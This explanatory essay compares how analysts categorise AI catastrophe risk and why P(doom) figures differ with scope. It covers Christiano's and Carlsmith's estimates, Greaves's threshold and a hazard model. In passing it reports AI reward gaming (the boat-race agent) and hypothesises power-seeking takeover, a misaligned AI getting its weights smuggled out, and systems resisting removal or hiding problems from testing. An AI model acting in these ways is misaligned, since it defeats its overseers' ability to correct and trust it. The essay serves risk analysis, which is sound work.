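# Misalignment, misuse and structural risk: how the choice of category changes estimates of AI catastrophe

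## The three categories and how they are used

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are often a single percentage, which gives one person's judgement of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. These figures are hard to compare because people count different things. Some count only misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims nobody meant them to have. Others add misuse, which is harm that people cause with AI on purpose, or structural risk, where competition and incentives produce harm that nobody planned. Most writing on AI catastrophe uses some version of these categories.

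The borders between the three categories are loose. For example, a few executives at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty to themselves into the systems they supply to their country's army, and later use those systems to seize the government. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts concentration of power under malicious use. It calls this "top-down" misuse, by governments and companies that entrench themselves, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, such as bioterrorism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts power concentration under systemic risk, its term for structural risk, next to mass unemployment. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice and ranks global problems, has a separate profile for it, *Extreme power concentration*. The group's top-rated problem is AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share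 human aims gain control over the world's future.

This disagreement is partly about labels and partly about what the writers have in mind. Grey and Segerie describe a slow process in which a handful of companies pull ahead because more data makes better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. Meanwhile, governments buy surveillance tools, which funds better ones. None of this requires anyone to plan a takeover. A deliberate coup would meet their definition of misuse, which covers states and corporations that intentionally use AI to cause harm. So the same outcome, a small group that nobody can remove, falls under different categories depending on how it comes about.

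80,000 Hours starts instead from the end state, extreme concentration of power, and lists several routes to it: power grabs, great wealth that lets its owners bypass institutions, and the erosion of most people's ability to see what is going on. The coup might not meet this definition, because no single government today makes all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one would be only a step towards extreme concentration.

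### What the terms mean

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of *misalignment*. The report is a review of the evidence, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries. In the example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in training had distinguished that goal from the one its developers wanted.

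The definition leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) restricts misalignment to cases in which the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, though it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. The choice of whose intentions count affects how the coup is classified. Military AI with a secret loyalty does exactly what the plotters at the company want, so it is misaligned only by the standards of the army that bought it, or of the public.

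*Misuse* requires a person with bad intent and a system that works. Bengio and colleagues report that in November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion. People stepped in only at critical decision points.

*Structural risk* is harm that arises from incentives, competition or institutions rather than from a single bad actor or faulty system. Grey and Segerie give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a small example. Trading algorithms reacted to one another in a spiral that wiped about a trillion dollars off the market in minutes, before people intervened and restored stability. Many authors call structural risk "systemic risk", which can be confusing because the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A terrorist attack planned with such a model could be a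 systemic risk under the Act but would count as misuse in the three-category scheme.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, whatever the cause. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and give as one example the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. A pandemic that killed everyone would be existential, as would a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as existential. If the regime in the coup example fell after forty years, the coup would have been terrible but not existential.

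*P(doom)* is informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, and it has no agreed definition. Somebody who gives a P(doom) of 10% may mean extinction by 2100. They may also be including permanent dictatorship, or assuming that someone builds superhuman AI. Readers can interpret the number only if they know which causes, outcomes, time period and conditions it covers.

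### From accidents and misuse to structure

Structural risk is a newer category than the other two. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, that the prevailing approach at the time was to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Misuse included deepfakes for political disruption and drones that carry explosives. Accidents involved systems that behave in unintended ways, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misreads the road.

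Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both ideas useful but thought they focused attention on the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers who think this way turn to ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. The chain is often much longer. According to one prominent account, European railways were partly to blame for the First World War because their interlocking schedules forced states to decide on mobilisation fast and all at once. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if the account is right, a technology helped bring about a vast war while it worked as intended and nobody abused it.

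They therefore proposed a "structural perspective", with a test of whether changing one agent would reduce the risk. Analysts of misuse and accidents expect that it would, whether the agent is a malicious user or a careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

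The structural perspective runs in two directions. In the first, AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. Better collection and processing of data might let a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A state that fears losing its weapons then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI weapons were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim to know how plausible this is. They see the same mechanism in cyber conflict, where a stronger offence would push states to break into each other's networks first, and in economic effects such as monopoly and the displacement of workers.

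The environment can also shape how people build and use AI. A documented case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case supports the point about incentives well. It supports the avalanche test less well, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim's life, although the incentives explain why such an engineer was hard to find.

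In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author interpret Zwetsloot and Dafoe as proposing a way of looking at risks rather than a new category. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, because any risk can be examined for structural causes. One can still ask how much those causes contribute to a given risk, or how far better incentives would reduce it. Whittlestone and the co-author concede that some scenarios need neither malice nor incompetence, such as competent people gradually handing control to AI because their rivals are doing so. These scenarios come closest to a separate category, and later writers have mostly treated structural risk as a separate category.

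The term "misalignment" has been replacing "accident", though the two cover different cases. An accident in the 2019 sense could be a car failing to recognise a pedestrian or a system working against its makers. Shah and colleagues, now including Dafoe, separate these. If an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance, they call it a mistake, and they expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to deal with most such cases. They regard a misaligned system as an adversary and propose to treat it as a security team would treat an untrusted insider.

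### Current schemes

Official bodies have not settled on one division. Besides the two schemes from early 2026 and from Google DeepMind, two broader ones appeared in the second half of 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July; the General Assembly had set up the panel in 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) followed in November, with contributors from Chinese companies and institutes and from universities and standards bodies elsewhere.

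| Scheme | Areas | Basis of the division | Where the coup fits, on its definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Mechanism of harm | Malicious use, though none of the eight risk headings is seizure of power |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Type of remedy | Misuse if the plotters are users; no area if they run the developer |
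| United Nations | Seven domains, including the economy, security, and human rights and democracy | Part of life affected | Security, or human rights and democracy |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential | Kind of impact, and for the catastrophic area severity | Misuse, or catastrophic risk; military AI is out of scope |

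The gap in the Google DeepMind scheme follows from its definitions. Misuse means that a user causes harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment means that the AI does. Neither applies if the developer's own leadership wants the coup. The coup is not structural either, since Shah and colleagues reserve that word for harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. They say that their four areas are not exhaustive, but anyone who used them as a checklist for estimating total risk would leave out a scenario that 80,000 Hours takes very seriously. The United Nations panel warns that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture", but presents this as one of several concerns about unequal power.

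The World Internet Conference scheme has a different problem, which is that its areas overlap. The first four are kinds of harm, but the fifth covers any harm that is widespread and hard to reverse. An engineered pandemic would belong under both misuse, because of who caused it, and catastrophic risk, because of how many people it killed.

### Categories for prevention

All of this is acceptable if the purpose is to decide what to do. Shah and colleagues group dangers that call for similar countermeasures, and say the result "is not a categorization". A developer can counter misuse by restricting access, securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and watching for suspicious requests. It needs better ways to supervise training to counter misalignment, and ways to contain a system that is misaligned anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe "risk sources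 that warrant intervention", and Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause so that readers can see where to intervene.

For that purpose, overlap between the categories is harmless and may even help. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to smuggle its weights out of the company. This is both misuse and misalignment, and they advise applying the safeguards for both. They leave structural risks out of their strategy largely because such risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer cannot supply, so the omission is not evidence of how likely those risks are.

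Overlaps and gaps between the categories matter more for probability estimates. Someone who estimated misuse and misalignment separately and added the results would count the stolen-weights case twice and miss any risk that fell outside both. "Loss of control" in the scheme of Bengio and colleagues raises a similar problem. They discuss it under malfunctions, but note that a person might deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, which is effectively misuse. They also set aside a "passive" form, in which people lose control by relying on AI too much, and take up part of it under systemic risks. A forecaster who wanted one figure for loss of control would have to draw on all three categories, which Bengio and colleagues describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

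Reducing the risk in one category can increase it in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that reliably follows instructions will also follow those of someone who wants to cause harm. If they are right, a forecaster who becomes more optimistic about alignment should lower their estimate of misalignment risk but may have to raise their estimate of misuse risk, so the total could fall by less than the misalignment estimate does.

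## How one set of beliefs yields several headline probabilities

Someone can honestly give several different P(doom) figures without changing their beliefs, because each figure can cover different causes, outcomes, time periods and conditions. These four choices make up the scope of an estimate, and few public estimates come with all of them. PauseAI, a campaign group that lists well-known people's P(doom) values, warns that the time period in particular is often missing.

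### One forecaster's full set of numbers

Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and in April 2023 he answered several versions of the question in *My views on “doom”* (Christiano, 2023). He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans die" to mean that more than half do.

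| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% AI takeover; 9% mass death for other reasons; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

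These numbers are from 2023, and Christiano asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. On another day he might say 33% or 66% instead of 50%. They are still a useful example because they all come from one person at one time, so differences of opinion cannot explain the gaps between them.

A journalist who wanted a single figure from Christiano could have correctly quoted 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Six weeks before his post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10–20%, between the median machine-learning researcher at 5–10% and the average person in AI alignment at about 30%. That range fits his figures for takeover and mass death reasonably well. If the list had been about the probability of an irreversibly damaged future, he would have appeared close to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,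 whom it put at 50% "on a somewhat related question".

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes twice. Takeover (22%) and mass death (20%) share the 11% in which a takeover kills most people, so the chance of at least one of them is 31%. The other failures bring the total to 46%. Mass death accounts for 20 of those 46 points. In the other 26, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, so on these numbers a ruined future without mass death is somewhat more likely than one with it.

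More than half of the 46% comes from scenarios without an AI takeover. Christiano expects AI to speed up technological change so much that something else may kill people soon afterwards. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubts that the distinction comforts anyone. A forecaster with the same beliefs but a broader definition of "from AI" would report a much higher AI risk.

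One commenter under the post put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After the clarification, the commenter concluded that they disagreed less than it had seemed, though their estimates still differed by around 40 percentage points.

The table's 22% for a takeover has no deadline, while its 11% for a takeover that kills most people covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Dividing 11 by 22 could therefore understate how often a takeover kills most people. Another commenter pointed out that if there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after those ten years, the proportion would be 14 out of 22, or 64%, rather than 50%.

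### How much has to be lost

Most of the difference between Christiano's 20% and his 46% comes from the outcome threshold, or how bad a future must be to count. The usual definition of existential catastrophe includes a second clause about lost potential, which puts the threshold where many people don't expect it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version is probably the most cited.

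Suppose that AI systems take the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach, and leave humanity the Solar System, where people live long and comfortable lives. Under Bostrom's definition, this is plausibly an existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost nearly all of its potential. Many people who talk about "doom" would not count it. Someone could therefore give a P(doom) of 20% and consistently believe that an existential catastrophe is 90% likely. This ambiguity also makes some public statements hard to interpret. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview that his probability of existential risk was between 0 and 10%. That is a fairly common view if he meant extinction, but an unusually optimistic one if he meant existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because it leaves almost no probability for futures in which people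 survive but AI systems end up with nearly everything.

Users of the online forum LessWrong have argued over whether the Solar System case belongs in the same category as extinction. Opponents argue that people judge the future by comparison with the present, and since nobody owns the galaxies now, missing out on them is hardly comparable to the violent death of everyone alive. They add that a war is "existential" for a country when it could destroy the country, and that using the word for a war that merely slows the country's growth would be a rhetorical trick. Defenders of Bostrom's category reply that it is meant to cover all the futures in which humanity falls far short of what it could have been, and that people who care about those futures need a word for them.

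A different objection accepts Bostrom's definition but denies that the case meets it. The definition concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, and AI systems could qualify. An AI that leaves the Solar System to humans, even though it could use the material, must have values that are not wholly alien, so it might do something good with the other galaxies too. On this argument, most people who feel relaxed about the case would change their minds if they learned that the AI would fill those galaxies with paper clips. This seems right, and it makes forecasting harder, because anyone who uses Bostrom's threshold has to estimate what the AI would want as well as whether it would take control.

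How bad an outcome seems also depends on moral views. Barnard, in *Taboo P(doom)*, notes that the loss of distant galaxies looks enormous mainly to total utilitarians, who judge a future by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. People who see less value in creating extra happy lives may worry more about a permanent totalitarian regime. Barnard also imagines two forecasters with the same P(doom), one thinking of an AI that takes human bodies apart for their atoms and the other of a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everybody may live very well. Preventing these outcomes would probably require different policies.

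A reply to Barnard describes a case that Bostrom's threshold excludes. Everyone dies, but conscious machines take over and spread a rich culture through the universe. On some views, this outcome is not so bad. Greaves agrees that being replaced by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors are intelligent and sentient in the way that makes humans matter. On such views, human extinction can happen without an existential catastrophe, so somebody who expected worthy successors could in principle give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe.

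Greaves also offers a more exact test, based on the expected value of humanity's future, which is its average value over all the ways things might go, weighted by how probable they are. Let V be that value as things stand, V_C the value if some event C happens, and V_X the value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V_C > α (V − V_X)

where α is a large fraction. In words, C has to destroy at least that fraction of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept itself is vague.

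The choice of α can change a headline figure a great deal. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a fairly benign AI takeover that would destroy 70% of what extinction would. The estimate includes the whole 20% if α is 50%, but none of it if α is 90%.

Greaves's expected-value test also helps classify regimes that might end. A reply to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post that turns the 2023 figures into diagrams, objects to sorting all futures into good ones and irreversibly ruined ones. It imagines an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before humanity gets another chance. That future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, so the 54% that remains after Christiano's 46% is not a 54% chance that things go well. By Greaves's test, a thousand bad years need not be an existential catastrophe if a very long and probably good future follows. Greaves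 gives the example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The test counts this as a catastrophe because the takeover has made a good future much less likely, whereas a definition based only on what remains possible would not, since the best possible future is still open.

Individual forecasters have found that the threshold for doom changes their own answers. In *Why Do AI researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?*, the writer began with a P(doom) of 80% and later revised it to 20–40%, after separating human extinction from other outcomes the writer disliked. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its writer used to say 12% in private conversation, warning that "doom" combined several concepts, and felt that the number did not correspond to any specific belief.

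### From takeover to extinction

A reader who knows the chance of AI takeover and wants the chance of extinction needs one more number: how often a takeover would lead to extinction. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he put AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. On what would happen next, he said that he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that literal human extinction is about 25% likely if misaligned AI takes over. Multiplying the two gives

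0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

or a 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction. Nothing about the underlying view has changed, but 35% puts Shlegeris among the pessimists and 9% would make him sound fairly moderate.

Greenblatt's 9% is the probability that a takeover happens in the next ten years and causes human extinction within the 300 years after it. He leaves out cases in which people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans, and he does not count people as dead if they have agreed to live on as digital copies. The 9% also leaves out extinction from later takeovers or any other cause, so anyone who wants the total risk of extinction would have to estimate those separately.

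The same beliefs yield a third headline figure, the expected share of the world's population killed by an AI takeover. Greenblatt expects that on average about half of the people alive would die in a takeover. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% gives an expected share of roughly 18%. Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over, which with the same 35% would raise the expected share to 31%.

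Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this kind should seldom change what anyone does. He says that, on typical views, it makes little practical difference whether extinction given a takeover is 10% or 90% likely. That may be right for people deciding whether to work on preventing takeover, since takeover is bad enough either way. But with the takeover estimate fixed at 35%, going from 10% to 90% raises the published chance of extinction from under 4% to over 30%.

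### Periods and conditions

Shlegeris's estimate covers the ten years after he wrote it, while Christiano's covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. Joe Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. The post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists versions of the term that cover five to ten years and others that cover up to two centuries. It also mentions that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any time.

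Converting a risk estimate for the years after powerful AI arrives into one for a calendar date requires a forecast of when it will arrive. Christiano gives a 20% chance of mass death within ten years of powerful AI. As an illustration, if powerful AI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and the 20% applied whatever the arrival date, the chance of mass death by 2050 would be at least 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. It would be a little higher because AI that arrived in 2045 might also kill most people by 2050. If those deaths came in 2054 instead, they would count towards Christiano's figure but not towards an estimate of mass death by 2050.

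The same person may give a low probability of catastrophe by 2030 and a high one by 2100 if they think that current language models will never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), but that real AGI would be hard to align. The choice of period matters much less to people who expect AGI to seize control almost as soon as it exists, because they place nearly all the risk in the first few years after AGI.

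Forecasters can also give very different headline probabilities while nearly agreeing about a particular outcome and period. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his P(doom) was about 12% and that his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. A commenter on Christiano's post gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The two nearly agree on extinction by 2050 and disagree mainly about the likelihood of other bad futures. Extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's P(doom) but only about a sixth of the commenter's. The commenter thought that Buterin was overconfident on this point and might raise his P(doom) if he considered the other bad futures.

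Conditions cause at least as much trouble, because speakers often leave them unstated. Christiano's figures account for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. When a commenter pressed him, he said that with no effort to avoid takeover, the chance that systems built by humans take over would be more like 50% than 15%. If that neglect continued indefinitely, it might reach 80–90%. The assumption about prevention therefore changes his estimate more than the choice between takeover and mass death does.

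He also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation. Companies would still want products that work, and their staff would still have some concern about safety, so it is hard to say which voluntary measures to exclude. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next hundred years, prefers unconditional estimates because it is usually unclear exactly what the condition is.

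The two probabilities in the exchange rested on conditions that sound alike. The commenter had given a probability of more than 95%, and Christiano contrasted it with his own 50% as evidence of a real disagreement. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, not that nobody tries. That assumption is much stronger and comes close to guaranteeing a bad result by itself, so comparing 50% with 95% does not measure how far apart they were. They did still disagree, since the commenter was confident that superintelligence will be much harder to align than to build, and Christiano thought that nobody knows.

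A reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that an unconditional figure makes the probability of catastrophe sound like a constant of physics, when effective regulation might lower it a lot. On PauseAI's list, the entry for the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, addresses this by giving 40% with a note that most of the remaining 60% consists of "we can pause". The note implies that Meindertsma would give a far higher number if AI development were certain to continue.

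### Why separate risks do not add up

Estimates also differ in the causes they cover. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gives about 5% for one kind of catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems seek power and disempower humanity. The first comment on it asked for an estimate of all AI-related existential risk as well. The commenter's point was that a narrow definition of misalignment risk pushes some dangers into a broader category, which lowers the estimate and may give readers a false sense of security. Carlsmith's is not the only estimate with a restriction of this kind. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compares a number of published figures and has to attach a note to several of them. One covers only AI that works against humans as an adversary would, and another only extinction by superintelligent AI. (Survey questions have similar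 problems with wording.)

Adding estimates for engineered pandemics and dictatorship to a 5% estimate for misaligned AI usually gives too high a total, even if all the figures use the same outcome, period and conditions, because a catastrophe can only happen once. If a pandemic kills everyone in 2035, no AI can take over from humans in 2040. A person who estimates the risk of takeover may or may not have allowed for that.

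A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that several independent causes could each bring about the same catastrophe, and that cause *i* has a constant hazard h_i, which is the rate at which it causes the catastrophe, given that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.02 per year means a chance of about 2% each year. If H is the sum of all the hazards, the probability that no catastrophe happens within t years is e^(−Ht).

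For cause *i* to strike first in a short interval dt around year t, the world has to survive until then and cause *i* has to strike in that interval. The probability of both is h_i e^(−Ht) dt. Adding this up over every moment from now until year T gives

P(cause *i* strikes first within T years) = (h_i / H) × (1 − e^(−HT))

The second factor is the total risk, and the first is the share of it that belongs to cause *i*. If the other causes did not exist, only h_i would matter:

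P(cause *i* strikes within T years, other causes removed) = 1 − e^(−h_i T)

This second probability is always higher, because no other catastrophe can get in first.

Here is an invented example with three causes over 20 years. The hazards are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are nobody's estimates.

| Cause | Hazard per year | Strikes first within 20 years | Strikes within 20 years if the others are removed |
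|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 0.02 | 25% | 33% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.02 | 25% | 33% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.01 | 13% | 18% |
| Sum of the column | 0.05 | 63% | 84% |

The true total is 63%, the sum of each cause's probability of striking first, since only one cause can be first. Three specialists who each studied one danger and ignored the rest would report the figures in the last column. Adding those figures would give 84%, and with more causes or a longer period the sum could pass 100%. The correct method in this model is to multiply the chances of escaping each danger: 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.82 is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe.

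Solving alignment completely would reduce the total risk in this example by only 18 percentage points, from 63% to 45%, because some of the worlds that escaped an AI takeover would then suffer a dictatorship or a pandemic. The risk from misaligned AI can therefore be given as 33% taken alone, 25% as its share of the total, or 18 percentage points as the benefit of removing it. A funder choosing what to fund should care most about the last figure.

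Adding the separate risks together is accurate enough when they are low, but can be misleading when they are high. If every hazard were ten times smaller, the true total over 20 years would be 9.5% and the sum of the separate figures would be 9.8%, a difference too small to matter in estimates this rough.

Christiano avoided the problem by stating each component as an addition to the ones before it, so that the 22%, 9% and 15% do not overlap. The 15% for other failures is therefore lower than the probability would be if takeover were impossible, because those failures would have more chances to occur. If his risks behaved like constant hazards, removing takeover would raise the combined non-takeover risk from 24% to about 27%. If takeover always came before the other failures, the figure would be 24 out of 78, or 31%. One commenter gave a reason to think the order matters, suggesting that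 "driving ourselves crazy" and similar failures would come later than takeover, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them.

A constant hazard describes some AI risks poorly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looks for historical comparisons for an AI disaster and separates risks over ten or fifty years from risks per event, such as the chance of disaster per invention. The danger of switching on the first superhuman system may be a risk per event. If it goes well, waiting another decade does not add to that danger. A one-off risk of 10% followed by 20 years at an annual hazard of 0.02 gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.67, or about 40%.

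The model also assumes that the causes are independent, which they probably are not. Some catastrophes may need two causes acting together, and then it is unclear which cause to count them under. Several causes may also depend on the same background condition. If a reckless race between countries would raise the risks of takeover, war and dictatorship all at once, then those risks are concentrated in the scenarios where the race happens, and they may overlap. Since overlapping catastrophes count only once, the total probability is lower than the separate estimates would suggest, even when they are combined by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one.

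## Counting only takeover by misaligned AI

The simplest way to avoid counting overlapping causes twice is to count only one cause. Writers who do this usually choose takeover by misaligned AI, and some call the resulting probability P(doom). *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an explainer from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, uses "P(doom)" to mean the probability of AI takeover and reports that estimates from people in AI safety range from under 1% to over 99%.

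Because people disagree so much about this one cause, it makes sense to estimate it separately. Most people find it much easier to believe that somebody might use a powerful technology to do harm than that a machine might seize power against the wishes of everyone who built it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes this difficulty in a reply to Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post against sorting AI catastrophes into those two categories. He writes that newcomers often assume talk of extinction must be about someone who wants to cause it, "even after the first 25 times" he has told them otherwise. Such a listener might accept a combined estimate of 10% entirely because of terrorists and dictators, and believe they agree with a speaker who was worried about misaligned AI.

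A claim about one mechanism is also easier to check than a broad claim such as "AI goes badly", which is hard to test with an experiment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) splits the case for takeover into separate claims that researchers can look for evidence on. Two of these are that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones.

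### Carlsmith's six steps

The standard breakdown of the claim is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the later version of the draft report that gave about 5%. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or business strategy (advanced capability). They also make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and they understand what they would gain from having power over people (strategic awareness).

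Carlsmith calls an AI system misaligned only if it behaves in unintended ways because of a problem with its objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. Not every misaligned system threatens humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. This could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain or keep power. It would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid.

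Carlsmith expects many misaligned systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team. They learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, though the reward didn't depend on these objects. Carlsmith calls the example rudimentary, and he lists this part of the argument among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. He thinks it is possible to train systems that plan well but never consider plans that involve seizing power, but that doing so would be "a delicate dance".

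The full argument has six steps, and the probability of each assumes the earlier ones are true. The table also gives later answers from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment to ask them about the same steps, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

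| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
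| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Step 3 is the alignment problem. Developers usually train an AI on some measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to score well. Researchers once rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it drove in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Carlsmith still gave this step only 40%, partly because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before release, unless the systems were hiding them.

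The doubts about steps 4 and 5 concern how people would react. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so step 4 requires people to respond to them badly. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far short of humanity losing control of its future.

These numbers are out of date. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in a May 2022 note, where he didn't specify which steps had changed. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain but keeps his original figures for the rest would also get about 10%. Carlsmith never treated the total as precise. Using low and high guesses for every step gave him a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

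Carlsmith's estimate excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power. It also excludes futures in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI systems, which he thinks may eventually be the right thing to do. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip one of the steps in his argument, for example because someone built the systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so.

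Carlsmith's estimates of 5% and over 10% have the same scope, so Carlsmith had become more pessimistic by 2022. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, because it has no end date and its wording isn't limited to misalignment. The same post names misuse by power-seeking people and AI-powered authoritarianism as separate threats, and readers can't tell how much these contribute to the figure.

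### What the breakdown reveals and what it may distort

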